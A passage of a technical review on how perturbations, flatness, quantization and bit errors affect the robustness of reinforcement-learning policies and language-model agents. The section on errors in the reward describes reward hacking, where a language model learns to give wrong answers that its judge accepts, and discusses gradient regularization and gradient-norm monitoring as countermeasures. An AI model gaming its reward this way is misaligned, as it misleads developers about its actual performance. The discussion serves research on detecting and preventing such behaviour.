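The large parameter changes made by ES reduced general knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with ES and rose to 78.3 percent with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The balance between old and new skills that ES achieved on small control tasks therefore doesn't carry over reliably to language models. A wide neighborhood of good parameters protects old skills less when the algorithm moves far at random.

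In the same experiments, moving the language model along GRPO's update direction lowered its accuracy on general tests faster than moving it equally far in a random direction, while the ES direction had much the same effect as a random one. With four billion parameters, a random direction has only about 1/63,000 of its length along any fixed direction, so random noise can easily miss a few harmful directions. The GRPO result differs from the one for PPO, whose ratio of 1.00 on small networks may not hold for a model this large.

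## Flat reward surfaces and robustness to changed actions and physics

For a frozen policy, robustness to parameter changes matters only if it comes with robustness to something else, such as noisy actions or changed physics. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that policies with the first kind of robustness also have the second. They trained simulated robots with PPO and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for flat regions of the reward surface, where nearby parameters also perform well. The resulting policies were much more robust to noisy actions and heavier bodies than ordinary PPO policies. However, the proof that flatness leads to this robustness has a gap, and the experiments don't establish that flatness caused the improvement.

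### From flat parameters to robust actions

Let R(θ) be the expected discounted return. Lee and Yoon call θ* an E-flat reward maximum if

$$R(\theta^* + \epsilon) = R(\theta^*) \quad \text{whenever } \lVert\epsilon\rVert \le E$$

and some larger change lowers the return. They call a policy Δ-action robust if its return stays exactly the same when a disturbance δ_t of length at most Δ changes the action at each step t, and some larger disturbance lowers it. Real policies will hardly ever have an exactly constant return, so both definitions describe an ideal case.

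Their proposition states that an E-flat maximum gives a Δ*-action robust policy, with

$$\Delta^* \le \lVert J(\theta^*)\rVert\,E + O(E^2)$$

Here J is the Jacobian of the mean action, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the parameters. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean μ_θ(s) and a fixed spread. A parameter change ε shifts the mean by about Jε, which is at most ‖J‖E long.
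2. Shifting the mean has the same effect as adding a disturbance δ_t = Jε to the action.
3. The return is constant within the radius E, so these disturbances don't lower it.

These steps show that disturbances are harmless if a small parameter change can produce them. Lee and Yoon then conclude that every disturbance up to length ‖J‖E is harmless, which does not follow. A guarantee would also need a lower limit on Δ*, but the inequality gives an upper limit, which is satisfied even by a policy that tolerates no disturbance (Δ* = 0).

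Suppose a policy has a single parameter b, which is its mean action at each of two steps, and the return is 3,000 − 1,000(a₁ − a₂)². Changing b shifts both actions equally, so the expected return is the same for every b. But a disturbance that adds 0.5 to the first action and subtracts 0.5 from the second lowers the expected return by 1,000. In larger networks too, a given parameter change shifts the mean action by the same amount whenever the robot is in the same state, whereas real disturbances can differ from one moment to the next.

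A return surface can be flat because the return hardly depends on the actions, or because the actions hardly depend on the parameters. Only the first makes a policy robust to disturbed actions. In the second case, J is small. Lee and Yoon suggest that SAM and common training practices keep J within a reasonable range, which they count as a benefit, but a smaller J lowers their bound on Δ*.

Flatness guarantees robustness to constant offsets. If the policy's last layer is linear, adding c to its biases adds c to the mean action at every step. A return that is constant within a radius E of the policy's parameters therefore stays the same under any constant action offset up to length E, such as a motor that always adds the same small extra force. A constant sensor error c is also equivalent to a parameter change, because it has the same effect as adding Wc to the first layer's biases, where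 W is that layer's weight matrix.

Changed physics generally has no such equivalent, because a heavier torso, for example, changes what the same action does. Lee and Yoon argue only informally that flatness should help when physics or rewards change.

### Adding SAM to PPO

SAM replaces each gradient step of PPO with four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of PPO's loss at θ.
2. Move the parameters to θ + ρg/‖g‖, where the loss should be higher.
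3. Compute the gradient at this worse point.
4. Go back to θ and update it with the gradient from step 3.

If the loss rises steeply nearby, the gradient from step 3 tends to move the policy away from the steep area. But the loss is PPO's surrogate objective with the sign reversed, and the humanoid experiments described earlier showed that the surrogate does not always match the return. SAM therefore aims for a flat return only indirectly, by flattening the surrogate.

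Lee and Yoon used ρ = 0.008 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 0.01 for Hopper. Their HalfCheetah policy has three hidden layers of 64 tanh units, with about 10,000 parameters in total. At their learning rate of 0.0003, a full Adam step is about 0.03 long, nearly four times ρ.

The choice of ρ matters a great deal. On Hopper, values of 0.001 and 0.005 gave little more robustness than plain PPO, 0.01 worked best, and 0.05 and 0.1 made training unstable. (Another passage in the paper names 0.05 as the best value, which contradicts this.)

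SAM computes two gradients per update, but training time does not double because collecting experience also takes time. SAM+PPO took 590 seconds to reach an average return of 3,000 on Hopper, compared with 547 seconds for PPO.

### Noisy actions, heavier robots and slippery floors

A simple navigation task suggests how robustness to parameter changes might carry over to changes in actions. An agent must reach a goal beyond two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. PPO learned the shortest path, close to the obstacles, while SAM+PPO kept a safer distance. A path with more clearance tolerates small errors, whether they come from changes to the policy's parameters or to its actions.

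For the main experiments, Lee and Yoon trained PPO and SAM+PPO five times on each of three robots in the MuJoCo simulator, with identical settings apart from SAM. They averaged each evaluation over 100 test episodes. They also trained two methods designed for robustness. RARL trains an adversary that disturbs the environment while the robot learns, and RNAC optimizes for the worst-case physics within a set of possibilities.

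The table shows what share of its undisturbed return each method kept in four tests. The first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every action, the second makes the torso 20 percent heavier, and the third reduces friction by 12 percent. The fourth adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards during training and evaluates the finished policy in the normal environment.

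| Change | Robot | PPO | RNAC | RARL | SAM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise | HalfCheetah | 31% | 37% | 68% | 76% |
| | Hopper | 46% | 38% | 58% | 61% |
| | Walker2d | 12% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| Heavier torso | HalfCheetah | 80% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| | Hopper | 48% | 53% | 98% | 100% |
| | Walker2d | 16% | 17% | 99% | 102% |
| Lower friction | HalfCheetah | 101% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
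| | Hopper | 51% | 19% | 69% | 78% |
| | Walker2d | 95% | 87% | 64% | 101% |
| Reward noise in training | HalfCheetah | 77% | 75% | 82% | 92% |
| | Hopper | 93% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| | Walker2d | 46% | 76% | 70% | 83% |

SAM+PPO kept the largest share of its return in 11 of the 12 rows. On HalfCheetah, action noise cut PPO's return from 4,758 to 1,469 and SAM+PPO's from 6,523 to 4,949. On Hopper with 24 percent more friction, SAM+PPO still lost more than half its return, falling from 3,588 to 1,571, though PPO fell to 581.

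The proposition could not explain these gains even if its gap were closed. It concerns worst-case disturbances that leave the return unchanged, while the test uses random disturbances that lower it. The test disturbances are also much larger, since noise of 0.2 in each of HalfCheetah's six actions typically has a length of about 0.49, some 60 times ρ. If the flat region were only as wide as ρ, it would guarantee nothing beyond a constant offset of 0.008.

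The noise in the reward test averages to zero, so it leaves every policy's expected return unchanged and only makes the training gradients less accurate. The result therefore indicates that SAM+PPO learns better from noisy rewards, not that the finished policy would suit a different reward function. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) is closer to this test. It adds SAM to agents that learn from a fixed dataset with corrupted entries, and reports that this makes them more robust.

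### Whether flatness explains the results

SAM+PPO also had the higher return before any disturbance, by 37 percent on HalfCheetah and 17 percent on Hopper. SAM may simply have trained better policies, which could lose more return and still score higher than PPO's. Walker2d is stronger evidence of robustness, because the undisturbed returns differ by only about 5 percent. With the heavier torso, PPO's return on Walker2d dropped from 4,957 to 782, while SAM+PPO's stayed above 5,000.

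In two tasks with discrete actions, PPO and SAM+PPO had the same return without noise. On CartPole both scored 500, and noise in the action preferences reduced PPO to 464 and SAM+PPO to 481. On a lunar-landing task both scored 200 and dropped to 175 and 188, respectively. SAM still helped, but by much less than on the robots.

Lee and Yoon also combined SAM with TRPO. Action noise on HalfCheetah reduced TRPO's score from 4,805 to 1,502 and SAM+TRPO's from 5,502 to 3,975. Their figures for TRPO under changed mass and friction are identical to those for PPO, probably because of a copying error, so only the action-noise results count as separate evidence.

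The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures curvature in the most sharply curved direction, so a lower value indicates a flatter policy. SAM reduced it from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah and from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d, but only from 131 to 81 on Hopper. Yet with a heavier torso, SAM raised Hopper's retained return from 48 to 100 percent. Such a large gain in robustness alongside a modest gain in flatness is hard to explain if flatness is the main cause.

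Comparing two training methods cannot show whether flatness itself makes a policy robust, because SAM may also change the gait, exploration and final return. A better test would take many policies with similar returns from one algorithm, measure the flatness of each, and check whether the flatter ones withstand more noise and weight.

RARL shows that robustness to changed physics does not require an explicit search for flat parameters. With the heavier torso, it retained 92 to 99 percent of its return on the three robots, close to what SAM+PPO retained. With action noise on HalfCheetah, it lost 1,584 points and SAM+PPO lost 1,574. But RARL's undisturbed return on HalfCheetah varies from 4,996 to 6,561 between tests, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

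RARL also protected against a narrower range of changes on Hopper. When the increase in torso mass went from 20 to 30 percent, RARL's return fell from 3,030 to 1,304, while SAM+PPO's fell only from 3,588 to 3,513. RARL also took about four times as long as SAM+PPO to reach a return of 3,000 on Hopper. If the developer can simulate a disturbance, training against it directly is still an obvious alternative to seeking a flat reward surface.

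### The scaling objection

The rescaling that makes fixed-size noise misleading in ReLU networks also distorts measures of flatness. Take a ReLU policy with two weights, whose action is w₂·max(0, w₁x). Suppose the observation x is always 1 and the return is −(a − 1)², so the best action is 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both produce it. At either point, the return curves downward most sharply with a curvature of

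$$\lambda_{\max} = 2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

The curvature is 4 for the first pair of weights and about 200 for the second. The two policies give the same action for every observation and respond identically to a disturbed action. Yet their curvatures differ by a factor of 50, nearly as much as those of PPO and SAM+PPO on HalfCheetah.

The proposition's bound partly avoids this problem. The second pair of weights makes the action about seven times as sensitive to the parameters and shrinks the radius within which the return stays nearly constant by the same factor, so the product ‖J‖E is the same for both pairs. An evaluator should therefore report J along with any measure of flatness. Lee and Yoon report the Hessian but not J.

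Perturbing each weight in proportion to its size also solves the problem. If both weights grow by 10 percent, the action becomes 1.21 for either pair. ASAM, an adaptive version of SAM, scales its perturbations this way during training, and Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, do so for measurement. They trained a language model on mathematics problems with GRPO, with and without SAM, then added noise scaled to each parameter's norm. The training loss rose by an average of 0.443 without SAM and 0.060 with it.

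The average increase in loss under Gaussian noise is a second common measure of flatness, known as the low-pass filter measure. For small noise with standard deviation s, it is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\,\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. It describes typical noise, whereas the largest eigenvalue describes the worst direction. Neither measures how often a perturbed policy collapses.

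Lee and Yoon used tanh networks, which lack this rescaling property, but the curvature of PPO's loss also depends on how random the actions are. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of an action a contains the term −(a − μ)²/(2σ²), whose second derivative with respect to μ is −1/σ². Halving σ therefore quadruples this curvature, even if the mean action responds to the parameters as before.

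Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed this on a simulated robot arm. They reset σ to its starting value every 500 training iterations and fitted the largest eigenvalue as a power of σ over 30 runs. It scaled roughly as 1/σ², as their theory predicts. A PPO policy with about one-seventh of the action noise of a SAM+PPO policy would thus have about 55 times the curvature, which would account for the whole difference on HalfCheetah. Comparing the two policies at the same σ would control for this effect.

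### Measuring distance by behavior

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) avoids the scaling problem by measuring how much a perturbation changes the policy's actions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For two normal distributions with the same σ, the divergence is ‖Δμ‖²/(2σ²), so a limit of 0.005 lets the mean action move by up to a tenth of σ. Under this measure, the two pairs of weights in the example above have the same neighborhood of behaviors. In practice, *SHAPO* approximates the average divergence by ½εᵀFε, where ε is the perturbation to the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix.

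SHAPO is a method for safe exploration, which aims to keep a robot from falling or hitting things while it learns. Like SAM, it moves to a nearby policy that the gradient predicts to be worse, computes a new gradient there and applies it to the original policy. This makes the update more cautious. Suppose an action lies three standard deviations from the mean and SHAPO shifts the mean by 0.1. In the simplified case that Mani and colleagues analyze, the action affects the update about 30 percent more if it was harmful and 24 percent less if it was beneficial.

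They also show that if the uncertainty about the parameters is normal with covariance F⁻¹/n, where n is the effective number of samples, SHAPO's perturbed policy is the most likely one at a chosen low quantile of the return distribution. This result assumes that the return changes linearly with the parameters, which makes the returns normally distributed. The sudden falls in return described earlier violate that assumption.

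Adding SHAPO improved return, safety or both across four safety tasks and several training algorithms. It also reduced the tail of the costs per episode, which average return does not measure. The 95th percentile of cost fell on Ant but stayed near 1, the cost of a fall, on Walker2d, so at least about one Walker2d episode in 20 still ended in a fall. Measuring distance by behavior worked consistently better than using raw parameter distance, which suggests that the scaling objection matters in practice. Applying SAM only to the critic did not make exploration safer and could raise costs.

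### Entropy and parameter noise

Entropy regularization, which rewards random actions, is another way to test the link between flatness and robustness. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten PPO policies at each of five entropy settings to control two chaotic systems. The entropy bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies finished training on the same objective. The researchers then added noise to the observations and measured the relative increase in cost.

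On the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, more entropy made the policies more robust. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable waves, moderate entropy helped, but the strongest setting made the policies less robust again. The trace of the Fisher matrix was larger for the less robust policies, so it tracked this reversal, which a measure that simply fell as entropy rose would have missed.

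But the trace doesn't involve the return. For a Gaussian policy with the same standard deviation σ in every action dimension, it is the sum of the squared entries of J divided by σ², so it measures how much parameter changes alter the policy's behavior relative to its randomness. A policy can have a small trace because its mean action is insensitive to the parameters or because σ is large. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues reasonably treat the connection to a flat return as a hypothesis that their results support.

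Parameter noise can flatten the objective without adding randomness to the actions. *Robust Policy Gradient Optimization through Parameter Perturbation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes collecting experience with the unperturbed policy and adding noise to the parameters only while computing updates. Averaging over the noise adds a penalty on curvature, much as evolution strategies do. The paper reports higher returns and greater robustness than PPO on continuous control tasks, with or without an entropy bonus. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) instead perturbs a language model while it generates its training answers, to explore more varied solutions.

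### Errors in the reward

A policy can also fail because its reward was wrong. In reward hacking, the policy scores well by exploiting errors in the reward it trains on (the proxy reward) without doing what the developer wanted. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that such exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the answer would lose the reward. They therefore train language models to maximize

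$$R(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla R(\theta)\rVert^2$$

where R is now the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This gradient regularization is closely related to SAM, whose perturbation of length ρ raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖ and so penalizes the gradient's length. At an exact maximum the gradient is zero however sharp the peak, so the penalty has to work by steering the policy during training.

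Their theory adapts the proposition of Lee and Yoon. It allows the reward to fall by up to L̂ within the radius E, a more realistic condition than an exactly constant return. It then limits how steeply the proxy reward can change with the action, to at most

$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D^*} + \frac{\beta}{2}D^* + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert$$

Here β limits how fast the slope of the reward can change, Z is the action noise, and D* is an action radius of at most about ‖J‖E. Because the radius again has only an upper limit, D* could be close to zero, which would make the first term very large and the bound too loose to exclude anything. The argument also assumes continuous actions, while language models choose discrete words, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge.

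The experimental results are stronger than the theory. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics problems while another language model judged its answers. Without regularization, its true accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent as it learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Accuracy rose instead to 55.5 percent with the usual remedy, a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, and to 67.8 percent with gradient regularization. In three runs with a smaller model, accuracy averaged 20.7 percent without regularization, 24.2 percent with the KL penalty and 41.0 percent with gradient regularization.

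Ackermann and colleagues also measured the effect of parameter noise directly. At checkpoints of a model trained to summarize posts, they tested 32 perturbed copies and recorded the largest drop in proxy reward. In each phase of training, this drop shrank along with the gradient norm, and the proxy reward became more accurate on the model's own summaries. In the mathematics task, the gradient norm rose when models began to exploit the judge. A developer could therefore monitor the gradient norm for signs of reward hacking without knowing the true reward.

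A low gradient norm does not prove that the reward is correct, though. A judge that gives full marks to every long answer would create a broad, flat region of high reward for bad answers, and gradient regularization might lead the model into that region. Ackermann and colleagues warn of this possibility but did not see it in their experiments.

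## Language-model agents under noise, pruning and quantization

Operators often change a policy when they deploy it, by pruning or rounding its weights, running it on hardware that sometimes flips a bit, or loading it into software that does the same arithmetic in a different order. Small control networks tolerate some of these changes well, particularly if they were trained with them. Language-model agents on long tasks can be much more fragile.

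### Filtering, bit errors and rounding in control networks

In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ul Abdeen and Jin set weights to zero according to their size in PPO policies for Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah. One filter removes the parameters below a threshold, another removes those above it, and a third removes those in a narrow band. The score is the filtered policy's return minus the original's, so a drop from 2,000 to 1,500 scores −500.

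Removing small parameters lowered the return at every threshold. Removing large ones sometimes raised it, for example at thresholds between 2 and 4 on Hopper and Walker2D. Most parameters are small, so removing those below even a low threshold deletes most of the network, while removing those above a high threshold probably deletes only a few. The results therefore don't show that a small weight matters more than a large one. A fairer comparison would remove equal numbers of each. The gains also need a second test, because the best score from many thresholds tends to be partly luck.

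*BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023) studied a simulated drone that flies past obstacles to a goal. Lowering the processor's voltage saves energy but makes some memory cells return the wrong bit. The drone's policy stores each weight in 8 bits. An error in the lowest bit shifts the weight by one rounding step, while an error in the highest typically shifts it by 128, about the size of the largest weight in the layer. The table shows the percentage of successful flights.

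| Share of wrong bits | Ordinary training | Training with bit errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| 0.01% | 84.0 | 88.6 |
| 0.1% | 69.2 | 84.4 |
| 1% | 33.0 | 74.8 |

The second training method computes each gradient twice, once with intact weights and once with flipped bits, and adds the results. At a bit error rate of 1 percent, nearly 8 percent of the weights contain at least one wrong bit, and the drone still succeeds on three flights in four.

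Each figure is an average over 500 random error patterns. At a given voltage, the errors stay in the same places on a chip, so each pattern represents one chip, and the return distribution under perturbation describes a fleet of drones. An operator would need the distribution over chips to interpret an average success rate of 69.2 percent, which could mean that every drone succeeds on about 69 percent of its flights or that 78 percent of the drones fly normally and the rest never arrive.

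Low precision itself need not hurt a control policy. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, rounded the weights throughout SAC training on five simulated robots. Policies with 2 or 3 bits per weight matched full precision, although HalfCheetah still needed 8 bits for its observations. They used a lenient criterion, counting a policy as a match if its mean return was within one standard deviation of the full-precision runs. Because these policies were trained with rounding, the result provides little evidence about policies rounded only after training.

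### A shopping agent and a household agent

Wang and colleagues tested that second situation in a language model. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on two tasks, three times each, using GiGPO, a policy-gradient method that clips its updates like PPO but has no critic. In WebShop, the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits a request. In ALFWorld, it has 50 steps to complete a household task in a house described in text. The agent writes one action per step, with no written reasoning.

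They then changed the trained agents in five ways: adding Gaussian noise to the hidden units (also called channels) of the feed-forward layers, removing those units at random, pruning the least important units, pruning individual weights, and applying quantization. The table gives success rates in percent for agents trained in the ordinary way.

| Change | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 87.6 |
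| Gaussian noise of 0.10 | 45.9 | 84.8 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.20 | 18.7 | 65.0 |
| 1% of units removed at random | 44.3 | 83.0 |
| 5% of units removed at random | 12.2 | 54.6 |
| 5% least important units pruned | 49.9 | 83.8 |
| 20% least important units pruned | 2.3 | 41.7 |
| 8-bit weights | 56.7 | 88.4 |
| 6-bit weights | 45.2 | 87.0 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.6 | 47.8 |

Noise and random removal of units lower success rates by similar amounts at similar strength. Removing a unit with probability p multiplies its output by either 0 or 1. This multiplier has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), which is 0.10 for p = 1 percent and 0.22 for p = 5 percent. Success rates under 1 percent removal are close to those under noise of 0.10, and those under 5 percent removal are slightly lower than under noise of 0.20. An evaluator who has measured one can therefore roughly predict the other.

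Removing individual weights harms performance much less than removing whole units. On ALFWorld, the success rate fell only to 84.3 percent after SparseGPT removed half of the feed-forward weights.

The rounding results also fit the size of the rounding errors. If the weights in a group of 128 are roughly normally distributed, the typical error is about 0.6 percent of their standard deviation at 8 bits, 2.6 percent at 6 bits and 12 percent at 4 bits. These sizes explain why rounding to 8 bits is harmless and rounding to 4 bits is not, but they don't explain why rounding to 6 bits hurts only the WebShop agent. That agent has a lower success rate before rounding, so it may often prefer the right action only narrowly. The WebShop figure at 6 bits is also imprecise, because the standard deviation across the three training runs was 9.2 points.

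### Why long tasks are fragile

If a perturbation causes an agent to make an unrecoverable error at 5 percent of its steps, the agent still completes about 77 percent of five-step tasks (0.95⁵) but only about 36 percent of 20-step tasks (0.95²⁰).

Most wrong actions do not immediately cause the agent to fail. In ALFWorld, the agent has to enclose each action in a pair of tags. If it omits them, the environment returns "Nothing happens" and the episode continues. The agent then sees almost the same text as before and is likely to repeat the mistake. In one episode described by Wang and colleagues, the agent had to put two bars of soap in a garbage can. Without noise, it finished in eight steps. With noise of 0.20, six of its nine recorded actions had malformed tags, and it failed.

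The first of those commands was correct except for its tags, and the environment's parser accepted it once Wang and colleagues restored them. An evaluator could repair tags automatically and rerun the whole test to count the failures caused only by formatting.

Other failures involve well-formed actions. A WebShop agent rounded to 6 bits found the right blouse, chose the right color and size, and then clicked on the size eleven more times until it ran out of steps. An ALFWorld agent that had lost 1 percent of its units took a CD back out of the safe where it belonged. These episodes resemble those of the HalfCheetah copies that run normally and then get stuck. Wang and colleagues selected the episodes as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each kind of failure is.

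In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence that interaction matters. They compressed 15 language models and found that 4-bit weights lowered performance by 1 to 3 percent on tool use and workflow planning, but by 10 to 15 percent on tasks such as text games and simulated science experiments, where the agent has to respond to an environment. The interactive tasks may also be harder, so length alone may not explain the difference.

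### A definition that collapsed policies satisfy

The definition of robustness that Wang and colleagues use, described earlier, compares each perturbed copy with the average copy and not with the original policy. In symbols, for perturbations ξ of size at most δ drawn from a distribution ν, a policy θ is (δ, ε, β)-robust if

$$P_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[\,J(\theta^{\xi}) \ge \bar J - \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\beta, \qquad \bar J = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[J(\theta^{\xi})\big]$$

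where J is the expected return. A policy that collapses equally under every perturbation therefore passes.

Because of this weakness, no policy can fail the definition under three of the five changes in the experiment. Removing the 20 percent least important units from an agent produces only one possible copy, so J̄ is that copy's return, and the return cannot fall below it. Every policy is therefore robust to this pruning with ε = 0 and β = 0, including the WebShop agent whose success fell from 57.0 to 2.3 percent. The same is true of the other two changes, rounding to a given number of bits and pruning single weights with a fixed calibration set.

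Replacing J̄ with the unperturbed policy's return would solve this. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the average WebShop agent would then pass at 8 bits but fail at 6, where it lost 11.8 points.

The experiments don't estimate β either. Wang and colleagues report the average success rate and its spread over three training runs, but β concerns the spread over many noise draws applied to a single policy.

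### When an update helps most perturbed copies

The theory behind their training method is the condition from Cantelli's inequality described earlier: at least 95 percent of perturbed copies improve or stay level if the average gain from an update is at least 4.36 times its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues apply this condition to a lower bound on the average gain,

$$m = L - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_\xi^2\big]$$

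Here L is the average improvement in the surrogate objective, A_max is the largest possible advantage, and α_ξ is the largest shift in action probabilities in any state under perturbation ξ.

With their discount factor of 0.95 and advantages up to 1, the penalty in m is 1,520 times the average of α². If an update moved 3 percent of the probability to other actions in a single state, under every perturbation, the penalty would be about 1.4, which is more than the agent could get from the whole task if the reward for success is 1. Ordinary updates are therefore unlikely to satisfy the condition, though it is a useful guide for designing an algorithm.

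Wang and colleagues also prove that a long series of sufficiently reliable updates leads to policies that meet their definition, provided the starting policy already meets it comfortably. If at most 5 percent of copies may fall more than 10 points below the average success rate, the success rates of the starting policy's copies must have a standard deviation below 0.6 points, apart from a small share of perturbations. A model that fails almost every task before training would meet this condition. For every later update, m must also be at least 447 times the standard deviation of the gain. The theorem therefore shows that robustness can survive extremely careful training, but not that training can make a fragile policy robust.

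For Gaussian noise, the variance of the surrogate improvement is at most Σσᵢ²Sᵢ, where σᵢ is the noise on hidden unit i and Sᵢ is the average squared derivative of the surrogate with respect to that noise. To keep the variance low, a training method should put less noise on units with a large Sᵢ.

### Less noise on sensitive units

Their method, SPrPO, applies this principle in four repeated steps:

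1. Draw noise for every hidden unit and let the noisy agent collect experience.
2. Update the parameters with the same noise in place.
3. Replay the batch once to estimate each unit's sensitivity Ŝᵢ and the squared length m̂ of the gradient, which stands in for the expected improvement.
4. Set the noise for the next round to

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\rho\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat S_i}}$$

with ρ = 0.2. If the objective responds four times as strongly to one unit as to another, that unit gets a quarter of the noise. The replay needs no new episodes, but the method still made each training step 67 percent longer on ALFWorld and 78 percent longer on WebShop.

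The table compares WebShop success rates for ordinary training, a version of SPrPO that gives every unit the same noise level regardless of sensitivity, and full SPrPO.

| Change | Ordinary | Same noise level for all units | SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 48.8 | 60.0 |
| Gaussian noise of 0.20 | 18.7 | 27.1 | 30.1 |
| 5% of units removed at random | 12.2 | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| 20% least important units pruned | 2.3 | 11.1 | 12.4 |
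| 6-bit weights | 45.2 | 48.3 | 55.7 |

SPrPO has the highest success rate in every row. Across three runs per method, its gains under noise and pruning are large compared with the variation between runs. The gain at 6 bits is only about twice its standard error, and the 3-point gain without perturbation could easily be due to chance.

Training with noise provides most of the protection against noise and pruning, even when all units get the same noise level. This uniform noise lowers ordinary performance by 8 points, and adapting the noise to sensitivity mainly prevents that loss. The share of its original success that an agent retains can be misleading, because a lower original success rate makes the share larger. At 6 bits, the agent trained with uniform noise retains 99 percent and SPrPO retains 93 percent, although SPrPO completes more tasks. The agent trained with uniform noise also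 retains a larger share in the other three tests.

The method also depends heavily on ρ. At 0.1 it was no better than ordinary training under most changes, and at 0.3 unperturbed success fell to 48.3 percent. Wang and colleagues report these comparisons on the WebShop test tasks themselves, so the results at 0.2 may be somewhat inflated. On ALFWorld, with ρ also at 0.2, success under noise of 0.20 rose from 65.0 to 75.9 percent.

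### The failure at 4 bits

SPrPO gave no protection at 4 bits. Its WebShop success rate was 8.2 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues point out that every method eventually collapses under extreme perturbations and that differences between nearly useless agents mean little. That is reasonable for WebShop, but the 4-bit agents still completed about half their tasks on ALFWorld, where SPrPO reached 48.1 percent, ordinary training 47.8 percent and SAM 59.6 percent.

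The kind of noise may be the reason. SPrPO perturbs whole units in the feed-forward layers, whereas rounding changes each weight separately and also affects the attention layers, which SPrPO does not perturb. At 6 bits, rounding errors may be small enough for general robustness to help. The obvious remedy to try is training with actual 4-bit rounding, as Kresse and Lampert did with control policies. *QeRL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with 4-bit weights can help a language model because the rounding noise encourages exploration. With added controlled noise, a model with three billion parameters scored 83.7, compared with 76.1 for similar training at 16 bits.

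Wang and colleagues also used the simplest kind of rounding, to the nearest step. Dong and colleagues tested methods that use sample data to limit the damage, which may be one reason their losses at 4 bits were much smaller.

*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) added noise to the weights of code-writing models and found that quantized versions withstood it better than the originals, with some exceptions.

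### Bit errors in language models

Random bit errors can be far more destructive in a language model than in the drone's policy. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in models with one to eight billion parameters, repeating each setting ten times. On programming problems, most faulty answers contained logic errors at error rates up to one bit in a billion. Above that rate, every faulty answer was meaningless text. The drone still succeeded on 84 percent of flights at 100,000 times that rate.

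The number format probably explains much of this contrast. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so an error rate of one bit in a billion flips about 112 of them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, each weight has one bit that, when flipped, can multiply a typical weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. About seven of the 112 errors would hit such a bit, and one may be enough to ruin every answer. In the drone's 8-bit format, no error can make a weight much larger than the largest weight already in its layer.

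On mathematics problems, the models deteriorated in stages, from faulty reasoning to mixed languages and unfinished answers, and finally to meaningless text. Wen and colleagues attribute the sharper collapse in programming to the strict syntax of code. But they used different models for the two tasks, which could also explain the difference.

Protected data-center memory typically has one wrong bit in 10¹¹ to 10¹², according to the figures they collected. At that rate, a seven-billion-parameter model would contain about one wrong bit at most. An average over ten trials gives little information about such rare events. An evaluator would need many more trials and should report the share of copies that collapse.

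### Differences between training and serving software

A language model can behave differently in two programs even when its weights are identical. Developers usually generate text with a fast serving engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. The two engines add numbers in different orders, and computers round after each addition, so the results differ slightly. In an example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), a model answering a mathematics question had written "The problem states". The most probable continuation was "that" in the serving engine and a colon and a new line in the training engine.

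Like rounding, this mismatch is a small change to the policy that nobody chose for its effect on the return. It is usually tiny but has a long tail. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by the difference d between the log-odds that the two engines give a token (a word or part of a word). If the training engine gives the token probability p, the ratio of its probability to the serving engine's is

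$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{d}$$

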